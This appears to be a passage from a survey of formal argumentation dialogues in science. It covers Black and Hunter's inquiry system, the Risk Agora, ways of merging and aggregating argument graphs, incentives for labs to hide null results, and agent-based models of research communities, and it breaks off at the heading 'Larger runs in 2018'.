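Black and Hunter designed their system for medicine, where agents cooperate and a wrong outcome can be dangerous. Each of the two agents has a finite set of beliefs, made up of facts and defeasible rules. Every belief has a preference level, and level 1 is the most trusted. An argument has the level of its least trusted belief (the weakest-link principle). As in ASPIC+, an argument cannot defeat a stronger one.

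The system has two kinds of inquiry. In a *warrant inquiry*, agents test whether an argument for a statement survives the objections to it. In an *argument inquiry*, they try to complete an argument that uses a given rule by looking for arguments for each of the rule's conditions. Agents can hold an argument inquiry inside a warrant inquiry or inside another argument inquiry.

There are only three moves: opening an inquiry, asserting an argument and offering to close. An inquiry ends when both agents offer to close it in succession. On each turn, an agent does the first of these that it can:

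1. Assert a new, relevant argument, built from its own beliefs and the other agent's commitments.
2. Open an argument inquiry about one of its own rules, if the rule might yield a relevant argument.
3. Offer to close.

In a warrant inquiry, the first argument for the topic becomes the root of a tree. Each later argument goes below the argument it defeats, and an agent may add an argument only if it changes the tree. The verdict on the root is then worked out from the bottom of the tree up, using the same steps as the grounded algorithm. To prevent circular disputes, a line of argument may not repeat itself, and if an attacker is only as strong as its target, any reply must be stronger than the attacker.

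Black and Hunter illustrate this with a simplified medical case. A surgeon's agent knows that non-cyclical breast pain is a reason for a mammogram and that pregnancy is a stronger reason against one. The patient's agent knows that she has this pain and is pregnant, but has no rules for drawing conclusions from these facts. The surgeon's agent opens an inquiry about the first rule, obtains the facts about the pain and asserts an argument for a mammogram. It then asks about the second rule, learns of the pregnancy and asserts an argument that defeats the first. The dialogue takes 17 moves and ends without a warranted argument for a mammogram.

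### A dialogue between Labs B and C

Labs B and C can use the same system. Lab B knows that it used bottle 12 and that its treated mice did no better than the untreated ones. It presumes that the stock was intact. Its rule is that K has no effect if the stock was intact and the treated mice did no better. Lab C knows that the K in bottle 12 had degraded, and its rule is that the stock was not intact if Lab B used a degraded bottle. Lab B's presumption has level 3, Lab C's rule has level 2, and everything else has level 1.

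| Moves | What the labs do | New commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Lab B opens a warrant inquiry into the claim that K has no effect. Lab C has nothing to add yet and offers to close. | None |
| 3 | Lab B asserts its argument for the claim. | The mouse result, the presumption and Lab B's rule |
| 4 | Lab C opens an argument inquiry about its rule. | None |
| 5–6 | Lab B asserts that it used bottle 12, and Lab C asserts that bottle 12 had degraded. | Both facts |
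| 7–8 | Lab B offers to close. Lab C combines the two facts with its rule and asserts that the stock was not intact. | Lab C's rule |
| 9–12 | Both labs close the argument inquiry and then the warrant inquiry. | None |

Lab C's argument is at level 2, so it defeats the presumption at level 3. Lab B has no answer, and the inquiry ends without a warranted argument that K has no effect. Lab B supplied one of the facts that defeated its own argument, which an agent trying to win might have withheld.

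### What Black and Hunter proved

Black and Hunter proved that every such dialogue ends and produces the same tree that a single agent would build for the same root argument from both agents' beliefs. The dialogues are therefore *sound*, meaning that any root argument the agents accept would also survive if they pooled their beliefs, and *complete*, meaning that the agents accept any root argument that would survive pooling. Earlier systems had weaker guarantees because they could miss arguments that neither agent could build alone.

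The proofs assume two agents with fixed, finite beliefs that both follow the strategy above and never invent or conceal anything. Black and Hunter expect an extension to larger groups to be straightforward. They acknowledge that pooled beliefs are a good standard only if the agents are equally expert. When a medical student and a consultant discuss a diagnosis, the better standard may be what the consultant would conclude alone.

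The verdict is also limited to the first argument asserted for the topic. Suppose Lab B also has its sealed sample, and its inference from the sample to intact stock has level 2. Lab B has two arguments that K has no effect, one that presumes the stock was intact and one that infers this from the sample. If Lab B starts with the presumption, Lab C's argument defeats it, and Lab B can use the sample to defeat Lab C's argument. Lab C cannot repeat its argument, so Lab B's argument is warranted. If Lab B starts with the sample, Lab C's equally strong argument defeats Lab B's, and Lab B has no strictly stronger reply. An arbitrary numbering of the statements decides which argument Lab B asserts first. A community using this system should therefore test every argument for a claim before concluding that the claim is unwarranted.

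Other researchers have proved similar results for different logics. *Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments* also compares the outcomes of inquiries with the group's pooled knowledge, and examines strategies for handling missing and inconsistent information. Fan and Toni's *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* proves a formal connection between many types of dialogue and three well-known argumentation semantics.

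### The Risk Agora

Black and Hunter's agents all have the same role. McBurney and Parsons (2013) instead began from a philosophy of science in *Risk Agoras*, first presented in 2000. They designed the *Risk Agora* to represent disputes about whether a chemical causes cancer, in which tissue experiments, animal tests, human population studies and comparisons with known carcinogens may provide conflicting evidence.

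McBurney and Parsons take their model of science from the philosopher Marcello Pera, who described science as a dialogue between an investigator, Nature and a sceptical community. The investigator proposes an explanation and tests it. The results are Nature's reply, which the community has to interpret. McBurney and Parsons add that anyone may contest an explanation and that every explanation remains open to revision. Because they reject universal standards for judging theories, they also allow participants to dispute the rules of inference.

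Any number of participants can join, and they may move at any time. They can do the following:

- *Ask and assert*: ask whether anyone has an argument for a claim, propose a claim, assert it more firmly, or demand and present the argument for it.
- *Contest*: dispute a claim, a premise, an inference, a consequence, or the stated degree of confidence in any of these.
- *Resolve*: accept a claim, change a degree of confidence, narrow a claim by adding conditions, or retract it.

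A participant who asserts both a claim and its negation must retract one of them. Each participant has a commitment store, and so does Nature. The community fills Nature's store by giving each claim the highest label it qualifies for.

| Label | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the claim |
| Supported | Someone has given an argument |
| Plausible | The argument's premises are consistent |
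| Probable | In addition, nobody has rebutted the claim |
| Confirmed | In addition, nobody has attacked the argument's premises |
| Certain | The claim is a truth of logic |

In McBurney and Parsons's invented example, one participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in humans because it does so in rats. Because no objections are on record, the claim goes straight from Open to Confirmed. A second participant answers that the human body produces the chemical naturally, and that such chemicals do not cause cancer. Both the claim and its negation are now Plausible. A fourth participant then points out that rats produce the chemical too and still get cancer from it, which undermines the second participant's argument.

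This last move changes neither label. The Agora has no reinstatement, so defeating a rebuttal does not restore the standing of the rebutted claim. In the dispute over K, Lab A's claim would remain Plausible even after Lab C had discredited Lab B's experiment. Attacks on inferences do not affect the labels either. Contesting the step from rats to humans is perhaps the most obvious objection, but the claim remains Confirmed unless someone also rebuts it or attacks a premise.

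In their later chapter, Parsons and McBurney replaced the top labels with "Accepted", which applies to a claim when every argument against it has itself been attacked. This restores Lab A's claim. Taken literally, however, the definition is too generous, because when two arguments rebut each other, both are under attack and both claims become Accepted. Dung's grounded rule avoids this problem by requiring that an attacker be defeated, not merely attacked.

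The paper describes a design rather than a working program. McBurney and Parsons planned software that would find arguments, compare them and combine them into an overall case, working from records of debates rather than running them live. They left for later the role of rhetoric and a way to weigh the consequences of a decision, which a regulator would need before banning a chemical. They also showed that a claim is Confirmed exactly when it has a consistent argument with no rebuttal or attack on its premises. This result assumes that participants eventually assert every argument they have, which the Agora does nothing to ensure.

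### Termination and computation

Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud (2002), in *An analysis of formal inter-agent dialogues*, defined a simple protocol for each of the three types of dialogue and studied how agents' attitudes affect the dialogues. A *confident* agent asserts any claim it has an argument for, while a *thoughtful* agent asserts a claim only if its argument survives the counterarguments the agent knows. Other attitudes determine which claims an agent accepts. A *credulous* agent accepts any claim backed by an argument, a *cautious* agent does so unless it has a stronger argument for the opposite, and a *sceptical* agent accepts a claim only if the argument for it survives the counterarguments the agent knows.

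Parsons and colleagues proved that all three protocols end whatever the agents' attitudes, because the agents have a finite number of beliefs and may not repeat a move. But an inquiry can end without finding an answer that the agents could have reached. Suppose Lab C knows that K spoils if a freezer fails or if the bottle passes its expiry date, and Lab B knows only that its bottle had expired. If Lab C first suggests a freezer failure, Lab B has nothing to add, and the inquiry ends before they consider the expiry date. Parsons and colleagues suggest letting agents put forward every relevant rule or go back and try another one. Black and Hunter's strategy avoids this problem by working through the relevant rules in turn.

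Deciding on a single move can also require a great deal of computation. For agents that reason in ordinary propositional logic, Parsons and colleagues found the following:

| Question the agent must answer | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Do my beliefs, taken together, imply this conclusion? | coNP-complete |
| Does some consistent part of my beliefs imply it? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is this argument free of unnecessary premises? | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
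| Can I build an argument against one of its premises? | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

Σ₂ᴾ contains the problems of Π₂ᴾ with their "yes" and "no" answers swapped. To answer the second question, an agent has to search the subsets of its beliefs for a consistent one, checking whether the conclusion holds in every case where those beliefs are true. The grounded algorithm is fast because it starts with arguments that have already been built. Parsons and colleagues recommend studying simpler languages. With Black and Hunter's if-then rules, an agent can quickly check whether given beliefs yield a conclusion, but it may still have an enormous number of subsets to search.

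### The burden of proof after a challenge

In the Agora, anyone who asserts a claim must give an argument for it on request, but need not defend it further unless someone produces a counterargument. A participant who contests the claim must also explain themselves if asked, either by giving a different degree of confidence or by asserting the claim's negation more strongly than the original claim. The second option seems too strict, because a critic can have good grounds for doubt without being surer than the person they are criticising. McBurney and Parsons's own example breaks the rule, since the second participant offers a Plausible negation against a Confirmed claim.

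In Parsons and colleagues' persuasion protocol, if two cautious agents have equally strong arguments for and against a claim, the persuader fails and the listener keeps its view. The result of an even dispute therefore depends on who has to persuade whom. For example, a tie leaves a chemical on the market if a regulator must convince the manufacturer that it causes cancer, but keeps it off if the manufacturer must convince the regulator that it is safe. Logic cannot determine which arrangement is better, because that depends on whether it is worse to sell a dangerous chemical or to withhold a safe one.

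When an agent challenges a premise, it seems best to put the burden of proof on whoever can most easily produce the evidence. If Lab B questions how Lab A assigned its mice, Lab A should have to answer, because it can check its own cage records. If Lab A has no records, the community learns that the assignment was undocumented, even though nobody has shown that it was biased. A critic who makes a claim of their own, such as that Lab A's callipers were faulty, should have to support it.

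### Stalling with endless questions

If nothing limits challenges, an agent can use them to prevent a dialogue from ending. Parsons and colleagues mention an earlier protocol that let agents question any statement at several points, so two agents could continue forever. Their own protocols forbid repetition and let an agent challenge only statements that the other agent has made. These protocols also let an agent support a premise with the premise itself. If Lab C challenges "the stock was intact", Lab B can answer by asserting that the stock was intact, and Lab C may not challenge it again. The dialogue then ends without Lab C learning anything from the answer.

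Agents in Black and Hunter's system cannot delay the outcome just by expressing doubt, because they cannot ask a question on its own. They have to assert an argument or open an inquiry with one of their own rules. The Agora is easier to stall, because anyone may demand an argument at any time, the proponent must respond immediately, and no rule forbids asking again. Stalling matters less for a system that records debates than for one that runs them. Parsons and McBurney's protocol for joint planning assumes that neither agent will try to filibuster.

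The rules should allow agents to ask questions, since people routinely leave out premises they think are obvious. *A Sound and Complete Dialogue System for Handling Misunderstandings*, by Xydis, Hampson and colleagues, deals with dialogues in which one agent omits part of an argument and the other fills the gap incorrectly. A methods section that doesn't mention how a laboratory stored its compound leaves this kind of gap.

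A reasonable compromise would be to allow one request for evidence about each premise and require a counterargument after a substantive answer. Lab C could then ask how Lab B had stored its bottles. If Lab B produced its freezer records, Lab C would need its own evidence, such as its analysis of bottle 12, to keep the dispute open.

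## Combining many agents' views, and agents who withhold evidence

Black and Hunter's two agents arrive at a single tree because they rank beliefs on a shared scale and withhold nothing. Laboratories, however, can read the same papers and disagree about which objections succeed, and a laboratory defending a claim may not publish a result that weakens it.

### Three laboratories that disagree about the attacks

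Labs 1, 2 and 3 all know the arguments x, y and z, but disagree about which attacks succeed. The grounded rule gives each lab a definite verdict on its own graph.

| Agent | Attacks | Accepts | Rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lab 1 | x on y, y on z | x and z | y |
| Lab 2 | y on z, z on x | x and y | z |
| Lab 3 | z on x, x on y | y and z | x |

The community could take a majority vote on each attack. Two of the three labs endorse x's attack on y, two endorse y's attack on z, and two endorse z's attack on x. The collective graph is therefore a cycle of three arguments, and both the grounded and the preferred rule accept none of them.

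A majority vote on the verdicts fails in the opposite way. Two labs accept x, two accept y and two accept z, so the community accepts all three. But every lab believes that some of these arguments attack others, so no lab could defend the result.

Chen and Endriss's *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation* relates a similar cycle to Condorcet's paradox, where each voter ranks three candidates consistently, but a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

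### Merging the graphs

Agents may not know the same arguments. Suppose reviewer 1 has read Lab A's and Lab B's papers on compound K, and sees arguments *a* and *b* attacking each other. Reviewer 2 has read Lab B's and Lab C's papers, and sees the analysis of the spoiled stock, *d*, attacking *b*. Neither accepts *a*, because reviewer 1 is undecided and reviewer 2 has never heard of it. No vote on their verdicts would lead the group to accept *a*, but the group would accept it if the reviewers combined their arguments and attacks into one graph.

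Coste-Marquis, Devred and colleagues (2007), in *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems*, propose a method for combining such graphs:

1. Expand each agent's graph to contain all the arguments. For a pair of arguments that an agent did not know, it adopts the view of the agents who know both. If they disagree, it marks the attack as unknown.
2. Find the graph or graphs closest to the expanded ones. Adding or deleting an attack counts as a distance of 1, and settling an unknown attack either way counts as 0.5.
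3. Determine which arguments to accept from the resulting graphs.

A third reviewer has read the same papers as reviewer 2 but thinks that Lab C analysed the wrong bottle, so in reviewer 3's graph *d* does not attack *b*. Reviewer 1 marks this attack as unknown. A merged graph that includes the attack is at distances of 0.5, 0 and 1 from the graphs of reviewers 1, 2 and 3, and one that omits it is at distances of 0.5, 1 and 0. Both totals are 1.5, so the method returns both graphs. The grounded rule accepts *a* and *d* in the graph with the attack, but only *d* in the graph without it. The group can accept *d*, but it still has to decide whether to accept *a* when only one of the two graphs supports it.

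Minimising the total distance follows the majority. Including every attack that anyone reports would be simpler, but Coste-Marquis and colleagues object that an attack reported by one agent would then enter the graph even if 999 others denied it. They also consider minimising the largest distance to any single agent, which gives a lone dissenter more influence.

Merging does not help Labs 1, 2 and 3. When all agents know all the arguments, minimising the total distance is the same as a majority vote on each attack, so the result is the cycle again. Coste-Marquis and colleagues mention that a community could consider only graphs without cycles. The closest such graphs are the three labs' own, each at a total distance of 4, which leaves the community to choose among them. Searching for the closest graph can also take very long, because there are 512 possible graphs of three arguments and about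 10³⁰ of ten.

### What a vote on attacks can preserve

Suppose three labs accept Lab A's argument *a* and agree that *a* and *b* attack each other. One lab thinks Lab B's experiment failed because of spoiled stock, another because it used too few mice, and the third because the callipers were faulty. Each lab considers the other two objections mistaken. A majority vote therefore rejects all three objections to *b*, which leaves *a* undecided even though every lab accepts it.

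Either answer is defensible. At least one of the three objections may well be right, but each was dismissed by two of the three labs.

Chen and Endriss studied when a voting rule preserves features that all the individual graphs share. Most of their results concern rules that decide each attack separately, looking only at which agents report it:

- *Avoiding cycles.* Suppose there are at least as many arguments as agents, and the rule treats all attacks alike. If no agent's graph has a cycle, the rule can guarantee a collective graph without cycles only by giving at least one agent a veto over every attack. The same is true of guaranteeing that the grounded set is not empty.
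- *Keeping accepted arguments.* Suppose there are at least four arguments, and the rule includes every unanimous attack and no attack that nobody reports. It can guarantee the acceptance of every argument that all agents accept only if it is a dictatorship, which copies one agent's graph. This holds for the grounded, preferred and stable semantics, among others.

Their result about the *nomination rule* is more encouraging. This rule includes every attack that at least one agent reports. If all agents consider a set of arguments admissible, it remains admissible in the collective graph, because any agent who reports an attack on the set also reports a counterattack from within it, and the rule includes both.

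Coste-Marquis and colleagues rejected this simple method, but it suits a scientific record better than their example suggests, because a critic should not need a majority to lodge an objection. The 999 agents who disagree should then have to explain why the objection fails, since the rule ignores disagreement that comes without an argument.

A veto might also be reasonable if it covered only an agent's own field, so that chemists could rule on attacks about chemistry. Chen and Endriss cite Li's result that such expert rights are incompatible with basic efficiency requirements if every collective graph must have a stable set.

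### Combining verdicts

Caminada and Pigozzi's *On Judgment Aggregation in Abstract Argumentation* assumes that all agents share one graph and disagree only about which arguments to accept. In its introductory example, three leaders agree to rescue a bank if and only if its survival is critical and nationalising it is legal. One leader doubts that survival is critical, another doubts that nationalisation is legal, and the third accepts both. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but two of the three leaders oppose the rescue.

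In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) found the same weakness in a rule that gives each argument its most popular verdict, and proved several impossibility results for rules that combine verdicts. Caminada and Pigozzi also describe a more general theorem about votes on logically connected statements. If a rule works for every combination of consistent opinions, always returns a complete and consistent outcome, respects unanimity and decides each statement separately, then it must be a dictatorship.

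This result does not apply to their *sceptical* procedure, because that procedure can leave arguments undecided and does not judge each one separately. In the first phase, the group accepts or rejects an argument only if its members are unanimous. In the second, it withdraws any verdict that its other verdicts do not justify. An argument stays accepted only if all its attackers are rejected, and stays rejected only if at least one attacker is accepted. The group repeats this check until no more verdicts change.

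As the earlier climate example shows, this can make a group withdraw a conclusion that all its members accept. A temperature record attacks a reconstruction, and two critics attack both the record and each other. Suppose one scientist accepts the first critic's argument and another accepts the second's. Both reject the record and accept the reconstruction, so the group initially does the same. But the group has accepted neither critic's argument, so it has no reason to reject the record and must withdraw that verdict. It must then also stop accepting the reconstruction.

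In return, the group never accepts an argument that any member rejects, and never rejects one that any member accepts, so every member can defend the outcome. This is valuable for a joint statement that all members must sign, but less useful for deciding what the evidence shows, because one stubborn member can block any conclusion.

The table compares the methods on the example of Labs 1, 2 and 3.

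| Method | Result | What the method gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority vote on attacks | A cycle, with nothing accepted | Protection from cycles, and some arguments that all agents accept |
| Nomination rule | The same cycle | The majority's view that an attack fails |
| Merging without cycles | A tie between the labs' own graphs | A single answer and fast computation |
| Majority vote on verdicts | x, y and z all accepted | Consistency |
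| Sceptical procedure | All undecided | Many decisions, including some unanimous ones |

For shared scientific claims, combining the labs' graphs seems better than combining their verdicts. With the graphs, the labs can see that they disagree about, for example, whether x attacks y, and look for evidence about it, which they couldn't do with only a list of verdicts.

### A laboratory that hides its own null result

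All these methods assume that agents report what they know. Suppose Lab 4 has tested a new drug, and the debate about it contains four arguments:

- p (Lab 4): A blood marker fell in the treated mice, so the drug slows tumour growth.
- q (Lab 6): The marker has nothing to do with tumour size, so its fall is no evidence about tumours.
- s (Lab 5): In an experiment, the marker rose and fell with tumour size.
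- r (Lab 4): A larger version of Lab 5's experiment found no relation between the marker and tumour size.

Here r attacks s, s attacks q, and q attacks p. The community ranks r above s and s above q, so none of these attacks is mutual.

If Lab 4 publishes everything, the grounded rule accepts r, rejects s, accepts q and rejects p. If Lab 4 withholds r, nothing attacks s, so the rule accepts s, rejects q and accepts p. A lab that cares only about getting p accepted therefore gains by hiding its null result, even though every argument it publishes is honest.

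Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé's *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* uses this chain to show that, under the grounded rule, an agent can gain by hiding an argument. Lab 4 does not need to predict what the others will publish. If either q or s is missing from the debate, hiding r makes no difference to p, so hiding r can never hurt Lab 4's case.

The conflict between r and p is easy to miss because r is not about the drug. The conflict appears only when Labs 5 and 6 add their arguments, so an editor who checked Lab 4's paper for contradictions would find none.

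### When full disclosure is the best policy

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, looked for conditions under which agents have no reason to hide anything. *Mechanism design* is the branch of game theory that asks which rules lead self-interested agents to a desired outcome. They assume the following:

- Each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible.
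- Agents can hide arguments but cannot invent them, because a verifier excludes anyone caught doing so.
- All agents submit their arguments at once, and the grounded rule evaluates everything submitted.

They prove that full disclosure is then every agent's best policy, whatever the others submit, if no agent holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of its own. An argument indirectly attacks another if there is a path with an odd number of arrows from it to the other, like the three arrows from r to p.

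The proof relies on the fact that adding an argument can remove an accepted argument from the grounded set only if an odd-length path of attacks leads from the new argument to the accepted one. An agent with no such paths among its own arguments therefore never removes one of them from the set by revealing another.

The condition is not also necessary in every graph, although Rahwan and Larson state that it is. In Lab 4's chain, r indirectly attacks p, yet a lab that counts its accepted arguments gains nothing by hiding r, because it has one accepted argument either way. Their proof uses a chain in which q attacks two of the lab's claims. In that chain, publishing r leaves the lab with one accepted argument, and hiding r leaves it with two.

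Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé studied agents that each care about a single argument, as Lab 4 does. Full disclosure is best for such agents if none of their own arguments directly or indirectly attacks the one they care about. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If Lab 4 also had scans that refuted q, its claim would survive even if it published r, so it would have no reason to hide r.

They also considered agents that can invent arguments. Honesty is then guaranteed to be the best strategy if, in addition, no argument that an agent lacks would directly or indirectly defend the argument it cares about. Almost any scientific claim would fail this test, since a researcher can usually imagine a result that would support it. The theorem is therefore a reason to check data for fabrication, which the acceptance rule is unlikely to discourage.

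*Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, by Pan, Larson and Rahwan, covers the same question for preferred sets. Changing the order in which agents speak would not solve the problem either. By a general result called the revelation principle, if some protocol achieves an outcome with self-interested agents, then a protocol in which they submit everything they know also achieves it. This is why Rahwan and colleagues study only simultaneous submission.

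### Unpublished negative results

The theorems offer little protection against labs withholding failed replications, which is where science most needs it. If a lab reports a positive result and then fails to repeat it, the failure usually attacks the lab's own claim directly. The lab's arguments then violate the condition for full disclosure, and the lab has a reason under the grounded rule to withhold the failure. Silence also has no effect under this rule, so a claim with no published failures has the same status whether nobody has repeated the experiment or five labs have repeated it and said nothing.

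One remedy is for funders and journals to give a sound null result as much credit as a positive one. A lab's preferences would then be closer to those in Rahwan and Larson's first theorem, and Lab 4 would lose nothing by publishing r. A lab whose null result threatened two or more of its claims would still have an incentive to hide it.

Another remedy is to register experiments before they begin. Rahwan and Larson consider concealment almost impossible to detect in practice, but registration lets readers see that a result is missing, even if they do not know what it was. A graph could include each registered study as an argument with an unknown conclusion, and mark the claims that depend on it as provisional. This would not reveal unregistered experiments.

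### Trust in sources

Readers who suspect a lab of withholding results may trust its other reports less. A community could include this in the preference ordering or the base scores, but nobody could tell from the number alone why the lab had lost trust or how to dispute the judgement.

In *Supporting Scientific Enquiry with Uncertain Sources*, Cerutti and Pearson (2018) propose a more open approach in which trust depends on the subject, so a laboratory can be reliable on chemistry but unreliable on statistics. They use ranked categories instead of exact numbers, and rate a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports. They also want people to be able to challenge a trust rating like any other piece of information.

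Walton's scheme for relying on someone's word provides a way to do this. The version for witnesses also includes the questions of whether the witness is biased and whether other witnesses independently agree. If Lab B's staff say they stored K correctly, evidence of bias attacks the argument from their word. That evidence need not affect Lab B's tumour measurements, which other people may have checked.

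Cerutti and Pearson's example is the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. A social media user cites a 1998 paper on 12 children, in which the parents of eight associated the onset of symptoms with the vaccine. A later study of 537,303 children found no association, and *The Lancet* retracted the 1998 paper. Cerutti and Pearson's system can assign default ratings, such as high trust for scientific papers on medical questions. This default would have favoured the 1998 paper over a sceptical layperson, which is a good reason to keep ratings open to challenge.

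When a source contradicts one that is equally or more trusted, the system flags the conflict for a human analyst. If the contradicting source is more trusted, the system assumes the analyst will accept it and discard the other. This saves work, but the analyst could miss a correct objection from an unknown laboratory. Cerutti and Pearson describe their work as preliminary and illustrate it with this one case.

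### Votes from copies of one agent

In a chapter of the *Journal of Applied Logics*, Bikakis and colleagues survey *social argumentation systems*, which let a whole community judge arguments. These systems suit online debates where people can vote on an argument as well as reply to it. They compute an argument's numerical strength from its votes and the strengths of the replies. Popularity can also determine an argument's base score.

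Suppose the base score of Lab B's experiment is the share of voters who approve of it, and 7 of 10 do. With Lab A's experiment at 0.8 and no report from Lab C, DF-QuAD gives the claim that K works a strength of 0.55, as before. Someone then runs ten copies of an AI agent, and all of them vote for Lab B's experiment. These votes add no new data from mice, but they raise the experiment's approval to 17 out of 20, or 0.85, and the claim's strength falls to about 0.48, below its starting point of 0.5.

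Votes are informative when different voters make different mistakes. If 11 agents judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If the 11 are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 60% of the time, like a single agent. This is the same problem as Lab A's two papers on the same mice, except that the community counts a judgement twice instead of a measurement.

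Giving copies different names or instructions does not make them independent if they still share a model and training data. Different models can share errors too, as a later section reports. But two copies may deserve some separate weight if one has inspected the raw data and the other has repeated the experiment. They should then add their new evidence to the graph as arguments that other agents can examine.

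Identical votes do not affect Caminada and Pigozzi's sceptical procedure, because its result depends only on which positions agents hold, not on how many agents hold each one. For the same reason, ten independent laboratories that agree count no more than one. A community that wants numbers to matter could count all copies of an agent as one voter, then check whether its verdict changes when it also groups agents that share a model, a data source or an owner.

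## Simulations of research communities that argue

The methods in the previous section combine views that agents already hold. In a research community, those views also determine which experiments people run next. If Lab B's failed replication persuades everyone to stop working on compound K, nobody will collect the evidence that might have shown the replication was wrong. More communication could therefore make a community worse at finding the better theory.

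Philosophers of science study this possibility with *agent-based models*, programs in which many simulated scientists follow simple rules. The programmer decides which theory is best, hides this from the agents, and counts how often they end up choosing it. The programmer can then change one rule at a time to see how much it matters, which is hard to learn from historical cases.

### How sharing results can hurt

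Kevin Zollman's 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* applied a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to science. In its opening example, four medical researchers know how well an old treatment works, but a new one might be better or worse. Each researcher works on the treatment they think is better, but only work on the new treatment provides information about which is better.

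Researchers A, B, C and D start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that the new treatment is better, so only C and D test it. The new treatment is better, but both experiments happen to give mildly misleading results. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so by Bayes' rule each result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

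If everyone hears both results, D's probability falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and the others fall to between 0.18 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment. Working on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If D had known only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have run another experiment. The chance of two such misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

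Zollman then simulated larger communities with three communication networks. In a *cycle*, each agent sees the results of two neighbours. A *wheel* is a cycle in which one agent is also connected to everyone else, and in a *complete* network every agent sees everyone's results. Over 10,000 runs for each community size, the cycle found the better treatment most often but was the slowest, and the complete network found it least often but was the fastest. Among all possible networks of six agents, success rates ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, and the average time to success from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand.

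Sparse networks do better here because a run of bad luck misleads only a few agents, and the others keep testing the new treatment. Zollman later used the term *transient diversity* for this useful property, in which a community explores rival theories long enough to identify the best one and then converges on it. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) points out that the mechanisms that produce this diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. In the medical example, some patients would keep receiving the worse treatment.

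Zollman reported that the three networks kept the same order when he changed the number of treatments or the difference between them. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015) found that the advantage of sparse networks does not hold up across a wider range of parameters and shrinks as the problem gets easier. With 1,000 patients per experiment, for example, the advantage is visible only if the new treatment's success rate is at most about 2.5 percentage points higher than the old one's. Larger experiments also reduce the advantage, because they are less likely to produce misleading results.

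### Theories as trees of arguments

Zollman's agents exchange results but cannot criticise them, so a simulated Lab C could not point out that Lab B's stock had degraded. *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) describes a model, designed in 2017, in which agents exchange arguments and attacks. Two of the model's designers, Šešelja and Straßer, also produced the graph of the continental drift debate that appeared in an earlier section.

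Each theory in the model is a tree of arguments. The first argument branches into four, each of those into four more, and each of those into another four, which makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 arguments. Each argument stands for a hypothesis that someone can investigate. An agent can normally reach an argument only through the one before it, so the branches show the order of discovery. Attacks run only between arguments from different theories.

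Agents start at the first argument of a theory and see very little of the rest. Fully exploring one argument takes 30 rounds, meant to represent 30 days of research. As an agent explores an argument, it gradually discovers the next branches and the attacks to and from that argument. An argument can therefore look safe because no agent has examined it closely, or defeated because no agent has found the answer to an objection.

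In each round, an agent can continue with its current argument, move to a neighbouring one or switch to a rival theory. If it discovers an attack on its current argument, it searches for a defence. It first checks the next arguments along the branches for one that might attack the attacker. If it sees none, it keeps exploring its current argument. This behaviour is based on the philosopher Imre Lakatos's view that scientists respond to an anomaly by looking for a way to turn it into a success.

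Agents also learn from one another through two networks. Every five rounds, the members of each small collaborative group share everything they know with one another. In the same round, each agent also has a fixed probability of sharing with an agent from another group, but it passes on only what it has recently learned about its current theory, as a scientist might in a paper or a talk. An agent that receives information does no research in that round.

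### How an agent scores a theory

Every few rounds, agents compare the theories using the arguments and attacks they know. A theory's score is the number of its arguments that are defended in Dung's sense, except that only arguments from the same theory can defend them. Suppose an agent knows five arguments of a theory, arguments from rival theories attack two of them, and the theory's other arguments defend one of those two. The three unattacked arguments and the defended one give a score of four.

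*Epistemic Effects of Scientific Interaction* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the model that specifies when an agent switches theories. An agent regards its theory as inferior if it scores below 90% of the best theory's score, and the agent can stay for ten such evaluations before moving. For example, if the best theory scores five, the threshold is 4.5, so a theory that scores four is inferior.

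A single discovery can change the scores a great deal. In one of their examples, three theories have seven known arguments between them. The leading theory has a score of one, and another theory scores zero because none of its three arguments is defended. An agent then discovers that one of the trailing theory's arguments attacks the leader's only defended argument. This answers an attack that had been blocking the trailing theory's other defences, so its score rises to three and the leader's falls to zero.

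### The first results

The 2017 design compared communities of 10, 20, 30, 40, 70 and 100 agents, with 100 runs for each setting. The probability of sharing with other groups was 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. The members of a group started either on the same theory or on different ones. *Reliable* agents reported everything they had recently found, while *biased* agents hid from other groups the attacks they had found on their own theory. A run was successful if, at the end, no theory had more agents working on it than the best one.

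Communities did worst when their groups never shared information. When the members of each group worked on the same theory, communities that shared constantly were faster than those that shared occasionally, and about as successful. Reliable agents in such groups succeeded more often than biased ones, though they were sometimes slightly slower. In mixed groups, bias made little difference, probably because colleagues working on a rival theory could report the same attacks.

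In Zollman's later work, by contrast, bias could help, because biased agents started out very confident in a theory and did not give it up too soon. Hiding objections also keeps people working on a theory, but it deprives everyone else of evidence. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a community can tolerate stubborn scientists more easily than scientists who hide objections.

With only 100 runs per setting, small differences mean little. A success rate of 50% would have a standard error of five percentage points.

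### Larger runs in 2018

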